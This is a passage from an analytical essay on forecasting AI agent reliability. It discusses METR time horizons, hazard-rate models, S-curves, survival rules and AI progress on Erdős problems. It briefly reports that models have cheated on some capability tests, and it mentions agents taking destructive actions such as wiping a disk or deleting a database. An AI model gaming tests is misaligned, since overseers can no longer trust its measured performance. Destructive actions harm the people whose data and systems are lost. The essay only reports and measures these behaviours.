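Forecasters can predict this kind of jump if they measure the error rate and know how low it must be for a given job. Different jobs have different thresholds, so many sudden changes in particular uses could add up to a fairly smooth trend across the economy.

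### Supplying the last missing part

Some work needs several abilities at once. A good slide deck, for example, might require a correct summary, a sensible outline and legible graphics. If a model succeeds at these 95%, 95% and 20% of the time, and the three are independent, it produces a good deck 18% of the time. Perfecting the summary and the outline would raise this only to 20%, but raising the success rate on graphics to 90% would bring it to 81%.

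Someone who looked only at finished decks would mistake years of good work on summaries and outlines for a stall. But fixing one weak part doesn't help much when another remains. If the outline also succeeded only 20% of the time, fixing the graphics would raise the share of good decks from about 4% to 17%. Forecasting such a jump requires knowing every necessary part and how well each one works, and a missing part may be hard to notice until the others work.

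### Finding a way to train an ability

Developers can also make sudden progress on an ability when they find a way to train it. The Peking University and Alibaba team struggled to improve the appearance of slides, because training a model to imitate good examples as text taught it little about visual design. The team then made part of this judgment task verifiable by devising five checkable measures of appearance. It used them as rewards in reinforcement learning, and the slides improved on all five.

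Reasoning is a much larger example. Researchers had known for years that models did better when they wrote out intermediate steps, but training models explicitly to reason this way began only with OpenAI's o1, first released in September 2024. Rapid gains on many tests followed. This kind of jump comes with the least warning, because an ability that nobody can yet train may show no trend to extrapolate.

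### Overlapping S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turn this history into a mathematical model. They assume that progress from any one technology follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and finally levels off. The steepest point is called the inflection point. They use one curve, *b*, for the basic model and another, *r*, for training in reasoning. Leaving out a scaling constant, the time horizon is

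*h* = *b*(1 + *gr*),

where *g* sets how much reasoning can add. Suppose *b* has leveled off at 10 minutes and *g* is 20. As *r* rises from 0 to 1, the time horizon grows from 10 minutes to 210, although the basic model has stopped improving. Someone who watched only the basic model would have predicted a lasting plateau.

The paper draws the opposite conclusion from Mollick's. It proves that when several S-curves, evenly spaced in time, are multiplied together, their product at first grows exponentially. Growth slows each time one of the curves levels off, and stops after the last. With three curves, the growth rate falls roughly from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0. Exponential progress can continue only if new technologies keep arriving.

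Ge and colleagues fitted their model to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released between February 2019 and November 2025. They estimated the inflection point at November 2024 for basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless developers find another breakthrough as large as reasoning. They consider both this forecast and continued exponential growth plausible. They acknowledge that their model has more adjustable parameters than METR's and that they tested it only on the data used to fit it.

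Their simpler version, with a single S-curve, has already done badly. It put the inflection point in June 2025. A curve of this shape levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so this version implied that time horizons would never more than double from their mid-2025 level. By April 2026, according to Mollick, they had reached 17 hours, well over double that level, and METR's test then became too easy to measure further gains accurately.

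The two-part model is harder to refute because, if progress continues past July 2026, its defenders can say that another breakthrough must have arrived. Both sides can agree that individual methods run out and that new ones sometimes replace them, but neither the model nor Mollick's position predicts how often new ones will come.

### What lists of inabilities leave out

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI newsletter, March 2025), Ege Erdil argued that present abilities are a poor guide to what AI will do in a decade. He reproduced AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, which left out question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important by 2025. A forecaster who only imagined better versions of 2016's systems would have missed all of them.

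The table shows that AI can gain abilities few people are thinking about, but it doesn't show that known weaknesses end quickly. To show that, Erdil would have to take the things Ng said AI couldn't do and check how many it later learned, and how soon. He extends his argument to weaknesses only at the end, where he says that many current claims about the inherent limits of generative AI resemble claims that would have proved wrong if people had made them about the AI of 2016.

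Erdil also thinks that extrapolation often works better for tasks AI can already do with some competence, and that reasoning from first principles works better for tasks it can't do at all or does very poorly. By this rule, forecasters should mostly extrapolate the trends in unreliability and hallucination, because models already complete many long tasks and often decline to answer when they lack the facts. His case for surprise applies better to retaining what they learn on the job, which models still largely can't do.

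Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do the tasks AI can't yet do. He treats AI progress as a search for an algorithm as good as the brain's, and estimates that evolution's search used at most 10⁴⁵ computing operations. AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total, and he expected that total to grow about a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10³⁰, this growth would cover 3 of the 15 tenfold increases needed to reach 10⁴⁵, so if success is equally likely at each one, the chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 is 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher than 10%, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. This gives a date and a probability, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that success is equally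 likely at every step across so wide a range.

### Dates, excuses and unexpected fixes

Mollick provides neither. He suggests memory, real-time learning and physical action as possible next breakthroughs, and warns that people won't get much notice. The wait can be long. In Hughes's compass example, ships had begun changing from wood to iron about half a century before the gyrocompass. An employer deciding whom to hire for the next five years needs to know whether a fix will come in that time, which the theory of reverse salients can't predict.

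The theory's defenders can also explain away any persistent weakness by saying that developers haven't concentrated on it yet, that another part is still missing or that nobody has found the right training method. And they can call almost any weakness a reverse salient once it has been fixed.

Some obstacles are also outside AI developers' control. Early in the twentieth century, London had 65 electrical utilities and 49 types of supply system, and its electricity was expensive. The problem was that Parliament had passed laws keeping electricity supply within local government boundaries. Hughes found that British engineers and their equipment were good, and a better generator would not have changed those laws.

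Work on other problems can also fix a weakness. Slide decks improved largely because image generation and coding did. So years of failed attempts to fix a weakness are weaker evidence than they seem that it will last. But this also undermines Mollick's advice to watch the bottlenecks, since a forecaster who follows only the work on one bottleneck may miss the advance that removes it.

### A prediction that could fail

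To test the theory, a forecaster would have to name a weakness before anyone fixes it, set a deadline for the fix, and say what work should become possible afterward. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures would be a good candidate. The five most accurate agents in the Princeton study averaged only 0.67 on this measure. Someone who believes the theory could predict that by the end of 2028 a released model will score at least 0.9 on the same tests, with most of the gain coming within a single year. They could also predict that within a year of that model's release, the share of working agents that take at most ten steps before a person intervenes will fall from 68% to below 30%.

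If the best score is still around 0.7 at the deadline, the pessimists will have been right about this weakness for at least that long. If it reaches 0.9 in small steps from one model to the next, that will support those who expect steady progress. If the score jumps but people still intervene as often as before, something else was limiting the agents.

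## The case that the weaknesses are shrinking steadily

Some forecasters think progress never stalled and AI agents have been making fewer mistakes at a fairly even pace. They think few people notice because an employer who needs 99% success finds an agent that succeeds 90% of the time no more useful than one that succeeds half the time. These forecasters rely mainly on METR's time horizons. The record for hallucination is much shorter and consists largely of the past year's fall in the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's tests.

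### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which first establishes how long each task takes a person. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than the ordinary kind. Where it has no reliable human times, it generally uses an expert's estimate.

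Agents then attempt every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent, it fits a curve that gives the probability *p* of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

METR chooses *h* and β to best fit the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% time horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

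A horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work, because METR's comparison is with a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. And the parts of a long task have to be connected, so METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

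### How fast horizons have grown

In early 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. Time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute spending.

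The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both under different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If everyone METR hired had worked at half an expert's speed, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but they would still double at the same rate. An error that affected only the long tasks would be more serious because it would change the growth rate. For example, METR may have had better people on the harder tasks, in which case horizons have grown faster than they appear to. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

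Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always mean the same amount of progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) say in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so some of the speedup since 2023 came from this easier range. But growth did not slow afterward. Claude Opus 4.6, released about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 12 hours.

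That 12-hour figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The test had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR found that leaving out publicly available tasks would cut the model's horizon to about seven hours, almost entirely because of its high scores on a few machine-learning problems. Models have also cheated on some tests, which makes the recent measurements less certain.

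In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks to the test, and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a 12-hour horizon. Nine months of growth from there gives about 29 hours at the old pace of one doubling every seven months, and about 68 hours at the recent pace. A 40-hour horizon, or one working week, is therefore a reasonable but uncertain round figure for late 2026.

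### A constant chance of failure

An employer who needs 99% success can't do much with a horizon at 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one into the other. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far into the task it is. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would then complete two days' work a quarter of the time and three days' work an eighth of the time. In general, if *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon,

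*p* = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*₅₀)

Taking logarithms and solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(1/*p*) / ln 2

An agent's 80% horizon is its 50% horizon multiplied by ln(1/0.8) / ln 2, or about 0.322. If its 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 80% horizon is about 13 hours. For a 99% success rate, the multiplier is about 0.0145, so the horizon is about 35 minutes.

Exponential growth would remove this limit fairly quickly, severe as it sounds. Forty hours is 69 times as long as 35 minutes, so the 99% horizon would reach 40 hours after about 6.1 doublings. That would take 22 months at the recent pace and 43 months at the old one. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten, which adds 3.3 doublings, or one year at the recent pace and almost two at the old. Karpathy's team at Tesla needed about five years for two or three nines, which is close to the old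 pace.

The formula also shows how steady progress can go unnoticed. Suppose a company wants 99% success on one-hour tasks. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time, and successive doublings of the horizon raise this to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The company tries each new agent and rejects it. At a 40-hour horizon, the success rate is 98.3%, still too low. At the recent pace, without any unusual advance in the technology, the horizon reaches 69 hours less than three months later. The success rate then passes 99%, and the company can suddenly automate the work.

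### Where the formula fails

Ord's formula overestimates the 80% horizons of some later models. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quotes METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The formula predicts 44 minutes at 80%. The error is larger for Opus 4.6, which had an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, compared with a prediction of almost four.

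Some of the gap may come from the curve METR fits to its results. The curve assumes nearly certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail even those, and these failures flatten it. A flatter curve gives a longer 50% horizon and a shorter 80% one. METR showed this by recalculating the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task of under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the results were now better, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The larger of these corrections would bring GPT-5 into line with the formula, or past it.

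Ord's formula also treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at the same task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandons the earlier assumption of a constant failure rate. If the chance of failure is highest at the start of a task, agents do better than the formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. This is bad news for employers who need high reliability, because agents can reach it only on the shorter tasks. The table compares Ord's original formula with METR's curve for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, using the steepness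 implied by GPT-5's two original figures.

| Success rate required | Horizon by Ord's formula | Horizon by METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 7 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 9 minutes |

On METR's curve, the 99% horizon would have to double about 8.1 times to reach 40 hours, which would take 29 months at the recent pace or 57 at the old one. That is a third longer than under Ord's formula.

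Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a falling failure rate in METR's curves can't show that agents get better at avoiding or repairing mistakes as they settle into a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that half are hard, with a 50% horizon of one hour, and that the failure rate stays constant within each task. Going from very short tasks to one-hour tasks lowers the overall success rate from nearly 100% to 73%. Going from eight hours to nine lowers it only from 35.6% to 34.0%, because the agent is already failing almost all the hard tasks.

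Repeated runs of the same task can help tell these explanations apart. In METR's older data, Zhao finds that a failure rate that rises during a task fits the results of five leading models better than one that falls. This finding depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and it could also mean that human time is only a loose guide to how hard a task is for AI. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

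### A floor under the error rate

Nobody has measured a 99% horizon on these tasks. METR explains that this would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at much the same rate. METR later found some support for this when it tested which of its curves best predicted results it had held back. The best one used the same steepness for every model, which would mean that the horizons at all success rates grow at the same rate.

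But agents may also make errors unrelated to a task's length, such as misreading a simple instruction. One of METR's alternative curves allows for this by capping success at 99.5%, a figure inspired by research suggesting that people fail about one trivial task in every 100 to 200. With that cap added to Ord's formula, the agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 99% horizon of 17 minutes instead of 35. It has no 99.9% horizon, because it fails more than one task in 1,000 however short the tasks are. Doubling the 50% horizon would not change that unless developers also lowered the minimum error rate, and lowering it would barely change the 50% and 80% horizons. The pessimists could therefore be right about high-stakes work even if METR's trend continues for years.

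### Small gains and long tasks

An ordinary test can make this steady progress look like a stall. An agent that completes each step with probability *p* has a 50% chance of finishing a task of ln 2 / ln(1/*p*) steps, according to the formula for compounding errors behind *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

| Success per step | Gain in percentage points | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | – | 34 |
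| 99% | 1 | 69 |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 138 |
| 99.75% | 0.25 | 277 |

A plot of the first column flattens out just below 100%, while a plot of the last grows exponentially. Pessimists who point to ever smaller gains and optimists who point to time horizons may therefore be looking at the same improvement. But the arithmetic doesn't show that errors will keep halving. If each halving takes several times as much computing as the last, growth in task length will slow once developers can no longer afford the increase.

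### Correcting mistakes

In these calculations, any mistake ruins the whole task. In practice, an agent can often notice and fix its mistakes, which is the main reply to the argument that small errors must add up to failure.

Suppose an agent with a 40-hour horizon divides a 40-hour project into 40 one-hour stages. By Ord's formula, it fails each stage 1.7% of the time and completes the project half the time. Now suppose that a test after each stage catches every failure, and the agent can retry a failed stage once. Both tries fail only about 0.03% of the time, so the agent completes the project almost 99% of the time with no improvement in the model. Without the tests and retries, the same gain would take about six doublings of the horizon.

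The result depends heavily on the quality of the test. If the test misses one failure in ten, the agent completes only about 92% of projects. Retries work only when failures vary from attempt to attempt. If half the failed stages would fail on every retry, the success rate drops to about 70% even with a perfect test. GPT-5's record suggests such repeated failures are common. Some mistakes do damage before any check can catch them, such as deleting a database or paying the wrong supplier.

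Error correction therefore helps most with tasks whose results can be checked quickly. A coding agent can run its code after each change, while an agent that writes a business strategy may not learn for a year that its second step was wrong. Quick feedback could partly explain why horizons for software have grown so fast, so forecasters have reason not to assume the same growth for work that lacks it.

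It is uncertain how well today's agents correct their own mistakes. Ord found that a constant hazard rate fitted METR's data, and he took this as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The people in METR's study did better on long tasks than a constant rate would predict. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, when a constant rate would have brought it down to about 6%. This may be because people are better at fixing their errors. But Ord points out that a group of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern, for the same reason that a mixture of easy and hard tasks does. To settle the question, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths, which METR's data do not include.

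### Why consistency can stand still while horizons double

The Princeton study found only modest gains in agents' consistency while their time horizons grew quickly. Both can be true, because a horizon measures how long a task an agent can complete, while the consistency score measures how often repeated attempts at the same task agree. An agent that always fails a task also counts as consistent, so as it improves, its score falls before it rises. The table applies Ord's formula and the Princeton score, (2*p* − 1)², to one four-hour task.

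| 50% time horizon | Success on a four-hour task | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6% | 0.77 |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0 |
| 16 hours | 84% | 0.46 |
| 64 hours | 96% | 0.84 |

The horizon grows 64-fold and success rises from 6% to 96%, but the consistency score ends only slightly higher than it began. The score dips far less on a test with many tasks, because some are already easy for the agent while others are still much too hard. The Princeton agents show a mild version of the pattern, with the lowest average score in the middle group. Replacing easy tasks with hard ones would hold the average down further.

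METR's data can also be used to estimate how long agents take to become consistent at tasks they already complete half the time. Zhao cites work by Merlet Echavarría, who estimated the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four. Averaged over models, this length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding on a single attempt. Ord's formula would make it four times shorter if every task of a given length were equally hard and failures were random. An agent with an ordinary horizon of 40 hours would have a four-out-of-four horizon of about 17 hours. At the recent pace, the latter would reach 40 hours four or five months later, provided the ratio stays the same.

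This doesn't address the rest of the Princeton results. A time horizon doesn't measure whether an agent can tell its successes from its failures, and METR counts a failed attempt the same way whether the agent left a file unfinished or wiped the disk. Horizons could double several more times without agents getting better at judging their own work or avoiding destructive failures.

### Clean tasks and real work

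METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of scoring it with software. In other fields it found similar exponential trends, but with very different time horizons. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the plot is unlikely to generalize because developers work hardest on the kinds of cybersecurity and machine-learning problems that METR uses. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that agents improve at what developers concentrate on. It is less useful for predicting when agents will become dependable at work that developers can't easily turn into training exercises.

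Naam makes the strongest attempt so far to measure the difference between benchmarks and real work, using figures from Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). His ratios imply that on real work, the 80% horizon was only about 12 minutes at OpenAI, 33 times shorter than the benchmark estimate, and about nine minutes at Google.

He also responds to critics who suggest that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. By Ord's formula, if agents had no chance at 15% of the tasks, whatever their length, the measured 80% horizon would be nearly four times shorter. Impossible tasks could explain a 33-fold gap only if they made up between 19% and 20% of the total. At 20%, no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length. Impossible tasks could therefore explain some of the gap, but would explain all of it only by coincidence.

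If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would lag about five doublings behind the benchmarks, or 18 months at the recent pace. Naam thinks the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend, though this covers only four months at one company.

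## What survival so far says about survival to come

Forecasters can extend the trend in METR's time horizons, but some weaknesses offer no such trend. For example, agents are poor at recognizing when they have failed, and a forecaster may know little more about this weakness than that it has lasted for years. Its duration so far is still evidence about its future, and probability theory offers ways to work out how strong that evidence is.

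### Two kinds of weakness

The hazard rate of a weakness is the chance that developers fix it in the next year, given that it has lasted until now. (Ord applied the same concept to the minutes of a task.) If the rate were known to be a constant 20%, a weakness would be as likely to be fixed in its tenth year as in its first. But nobody knows the hazard rates of AI weaknesses, so every year without a fix is a reason to think the rate is low.

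Suppose 70% of weaknesses are tractable, with a 50% chance of a fix each year, and 30% are hard, with a 5% chance. Nobody can tell them apart in advance. The chance of a fix in the first year is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 37%. Out of 100 such weaknesses, about 29 are still unfixed after four years. About 4 of these are tractable (70 × 0.5⁴) and 24 are hard (30 × 0.95⁴), so a survivor has about an 85% chance of being hard. Its chance of a fix in the fifth year is only about 12%.

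| Years survived | Chance that the weakness is hard | Chance of a fix in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 37% |
| 1 | 45% | 30% |
| 2 | 61% | 23% |
| 4 | 85% | 12% |
| 8 | 99% | 6% |

No single weakness gets harder over these years. The chance of a fix falls because developers have already removed most of the tractable ones.

This supports the pessimists only up to a point. The chance of a fix never drops below 5% a year, and even a hard weakness has a 40% chance of a fix within ten years. Survival is weak evidence that a weakness is permanent. If 3 of the 30 hard weaknesses were impossible to fix, the chance that a given weakness was one of them would rise from 3% at the start to only about 10% if it survived four years. The results also depend on the starting shares, which are guesses. If only 10% of weaknesses were hard, the chance of a fix in the fifth year would be 23%.

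### A rule that uses only age

Under a well-known rule that doesn't depend on such guesses, something that has lasted for time *t* has a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of lasting a further time *s*. A weakness that has survived four years of attempts to fix it would then have an 80% chance of lasting another year and a 50% chance of lasting another four.

As Ord (2023) recounts in *The Lindy Effect*, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned this way at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott assumed he was visiting at a random point in the Wall's life and inferred that it had an even chance of lasting between 2.66 and 24 more years. The Wall fell 20 years later, within that range.

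Gott later derived the rule by assuming almost no knowledge of the total lifespan *T*. If every order of magnitude is equally likely for *T*, its probability density is proportional to 1/*T*. A visitor who arrives at a random time is less likely to arrive at exactly age *t* if the lifespan is long, which adds another factor of 1/*T*. The probability of surviving at least *s* longer is the area under 1/*T*² beyond *t* + *s* divided by the area beyond *t*, which equals *t*/(*t* + *s*).

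Ord shows that almost the same rule follows from a constant but unknown hazard rate, if every rate up to some maximum is equally likely. This is an example of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things with longer pasts to have longer futures. The effect can appear even when the hazard rate rises over time, as long as nobody knows how high it is. Forecasters should therefore expect a weakness to last longer the older it gets, even if developers are getting better at fixing it every year. But the effect disappears if the hazard rate grows exponentially.

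A similar formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds after *n* failures at 1/(*n* + 2). For a weakness that has survived four yearly attempts, that is 17%, between the 12% of the two-type example and the 20% of Gott's rule.

The main defect of Gott's rule is that it ignores everything except age. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* points out that when Gott was 46, the rule implied a one-in-three chance of living past 139. Gott also tested the rule on 44 Broadway plays, and all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within the predicted range. But that range ran from 1/39 of a play's age to 39 times its age, so a play was unlikely to close outside it. Forecasters usually know more about an AI weakness than its age, so they should use the rule only as a starting point.

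The rule also assumes that a weakness ends on a particular date, so before counting the years, a forecaster has to choose the level of performance at which the weakness counts as fixed.

### Counting effort instead of years

Counting years gives a year in which ten people worked on a problem the same weight as a year in which thousands did. The rule can instead count effort, measured in money, computing power or researchers' time. If effort doubles every year, developers put in 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in the first four years, 15 in all, and 16 in the fifth. The chance that the weakness survives the fifth year is then 15/31, or about 48%, instead of the 80% that comes from counting years.

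Under this assumption, a weakness has close to a one-half chance of being fixed each year, however old it is, because each year's effort roughly equals all the effort before it. Someone who measures a weakness's survival in years can therefore be much more pessimistic about a fix than someone who measures it in effort, even though both are using the same record.

Open Philanthropy, a research funder, compared ways of counting failed attempts when it forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that could do people's intellectual work in general. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the method, which generalizes Laplace's formula. When Open Philanthropy counted each year since 1956 as one failed attempt, its central estimate was a 4% chance of success by 2036. Counting researcher-years or computing power instead made the estimate two to four times higher.

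Measuring a problem's survival by effort instead of time doesn't always make a solution look more likely, though. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* suggests giving each doubling of effort an equal chance of success, up to the greatest difficulty the problem could plausibly have. Raising total effort from 15 units to 31 then has a 17% chance of solving the problem if that limit is 1,000 units, and a 6.5% chance if it is a million. These figures assume that a solution exists, so a forecaster has to multiply them by the probability that one does.

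The past four years offer a test of the clocks. A weakness that survived its first year had a 1 in 4 chance of surviving through the fourth by the calendar, 1 in 15 if effort doubled yearly, and 1 in 1,111 if effort grew tenfold a year, as Arachne estimates for effective compute. Hallucination and unreliability both survived. Although people may talk about them because they survived, their survival is still good evidence that total compute is the wrong clock for them, probably because so little of it went toward fixing them.

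*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) is a rare measurement of what extra effort achieves. Models tried to prove or disprove 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, writing their answers in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Each tenfold increase in spending raised the share solved by about ten percentage points. With up to $200 per conjecture, the best model solved 44% of a random sample of 100. At that rate, another tenfold increase would raise the share to about 54%, solving about 18% of the conjectures still open. Gott's rule, applied to dollars spent instead of time, would have predicted that 90% of them would be solved.

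Switching to a different system had a larger effect than spending more. AlphaProof Nexus, an elaborate Google DeepMind system, had solved 9% of the full set. Claude Opus 4.8, which came out about three months after the model inside that system, solved 30% at a similar cost. Achieving the same gain through spending alone would take roughly a hundredfold increase. But the next generation of models added only a few percentage points, so a new model doesn't always bring a large gain.

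### Which clock suits which weakness

Compute is a reasonable measure of how long a weakness has lasted in abilities that developers can train with automatic feedback, such as fixing code that fails a test. For learning on the job, which may need a new idea, researchers' time and the number of approaches they have tried are better measures.

Some lessons come only from failures in real use. For these, the natural measure of time is the number of jobs agents have done. Where that number grows slowly, as with company acquisitions, calendar time is a fair substitute.

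A weakness's age should be counted from when developers began seriously trying to fix it. If they began serious work on agents' inconsistency only a year ago, it has a 50% chance of lasting another year under Gott's rule, not the 80% that its full age would suggest.

There is little data on effort. *LLLMs* (2025) searched 250,000 papers and found 14,648 about the limitations of language models, published between 2022 and early 2025. Reasoning was the most studied limitation, followed by generalization, hallucination, bias and security. In the larger of its two collections, the share of papers about language models rose nearly eightfold over the period, and work on their limitations grew even faster. Eightfold growth in three years means doubling every year, so the example above is plausible for academic attention. But we can't tell from a count of papers what AI companies spent, or whether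 researchers tried anything new.

### How long mathematical problems stay open

AI weaknesses have too short a history for us to estimate their hazard rates, but mathematicians have recorded for centuries when problems were posed and solved. AI Impacts, a forecasting group, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports that their survival closely fits a constant hazard rate with a half-life of 117 years, or about a 0.6% chance of resolution each year. Hisano and Sornette, in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012), could not rule out a constant rate of 1% a year in their own data.

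A constant rate seems to contradict the Lindy effect. By Gott's rule, a 20-year-old conjecture has about a 5% chance of being resolved in the next year and a 200-year-old one about 0.5%, while a constant rate gives both the same chance. Growing effort could reconcile the two. If the number of mathematicians rises by a steady percentage each year, Gott's rule also gives a roughly constant chance per year when age is measured in total effort instead of years. Hisano and Sornette warn that this growth hides the true pattern, and that the data are too sparse for firm conclusions. Famous conjectures are also an unusual sample, since some became famous by being hard to prove.

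### How AI changed the rate

Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogs on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from open to solved in the 20 months to August 2025, or five to six a month. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a tracker of Bloom's site, counts 177 from September 2025 to mid-October 2026, or about 13 a month. Both figures include problems with old proofs that people had only just found. The pace was uneven, with 28 in January 2026 and 3 in June.

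AI was responsible for much of the increase. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cites a public register that, by the end of June, listed 57 Erdős problems under AI working essentially alone and 116 under people working with AI. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) looked at 110 recently solved problems from across mathematics, and 55 of the solutions credit an AI system with the key ideas.

A problem's age has become a poor guide to whether it will stay unsolved. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dated from 1946. A year earlier, Gott's rule, applied to the conjecture's age in calendar years, would have given it a 1 in 80 chance of being resolved within twelve months. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) counts 717 named open problems in papers from March to August 2026 that used AI for substantive mathematics. The papers describe 510 as fully resolved.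 Of the 329 problems with a known date, 68 were from before 1990.

That 71% is not a success rate, because mathematicians seldom write papers about failed attempts. Terence Tao said in a lecture quoted in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, "Successes are announced and failures are not." In a database that also records failures, AI succeeded on only 1% to 2% of its attempts at Erdős problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

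Models have improved a great deal since then, but they still fail to solve many important problems. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 open problems as significant and difficult. With $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two and four other models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. The other 63 remained unsolved, in most cases after two to five attempts each.

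Progress was faster on another set of 49 open problems, which mathematicians and physicists began writing in May 2026. About three months later, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), AI had solved five alone and people working with AI had solved five more. The solved problems included six of the 22 rated moderately interesting, but also one of the three rated as breakthroughs.

These results show that one new tool can make many old problems more likely to be solved in any given year. They don't show that AI weaknesses will also become more likely to be fixed. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but no test can confirm as conclusively that a model has stopped hallucinating.

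### Hard problems and bad approaches

Years of failure can mean that a problem is hard or that people have been using the wrong approach. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) separates these two explanations. In Wu's model, an approach is either flawed and never works, or valid and works sooner on an easy problem than on a hard one.

The two-type example changes a lot if each approach has only a 50% chance of being valid. Four years of failure with one approach then raise the chance that the problem is hard from 30% to just 42%, instead of 85%, because the approach itself may be invalid. In the fifth year, the same approach has under a 3% chance of success, while a new one has about 15%, close to the 18% that the first had at the start.

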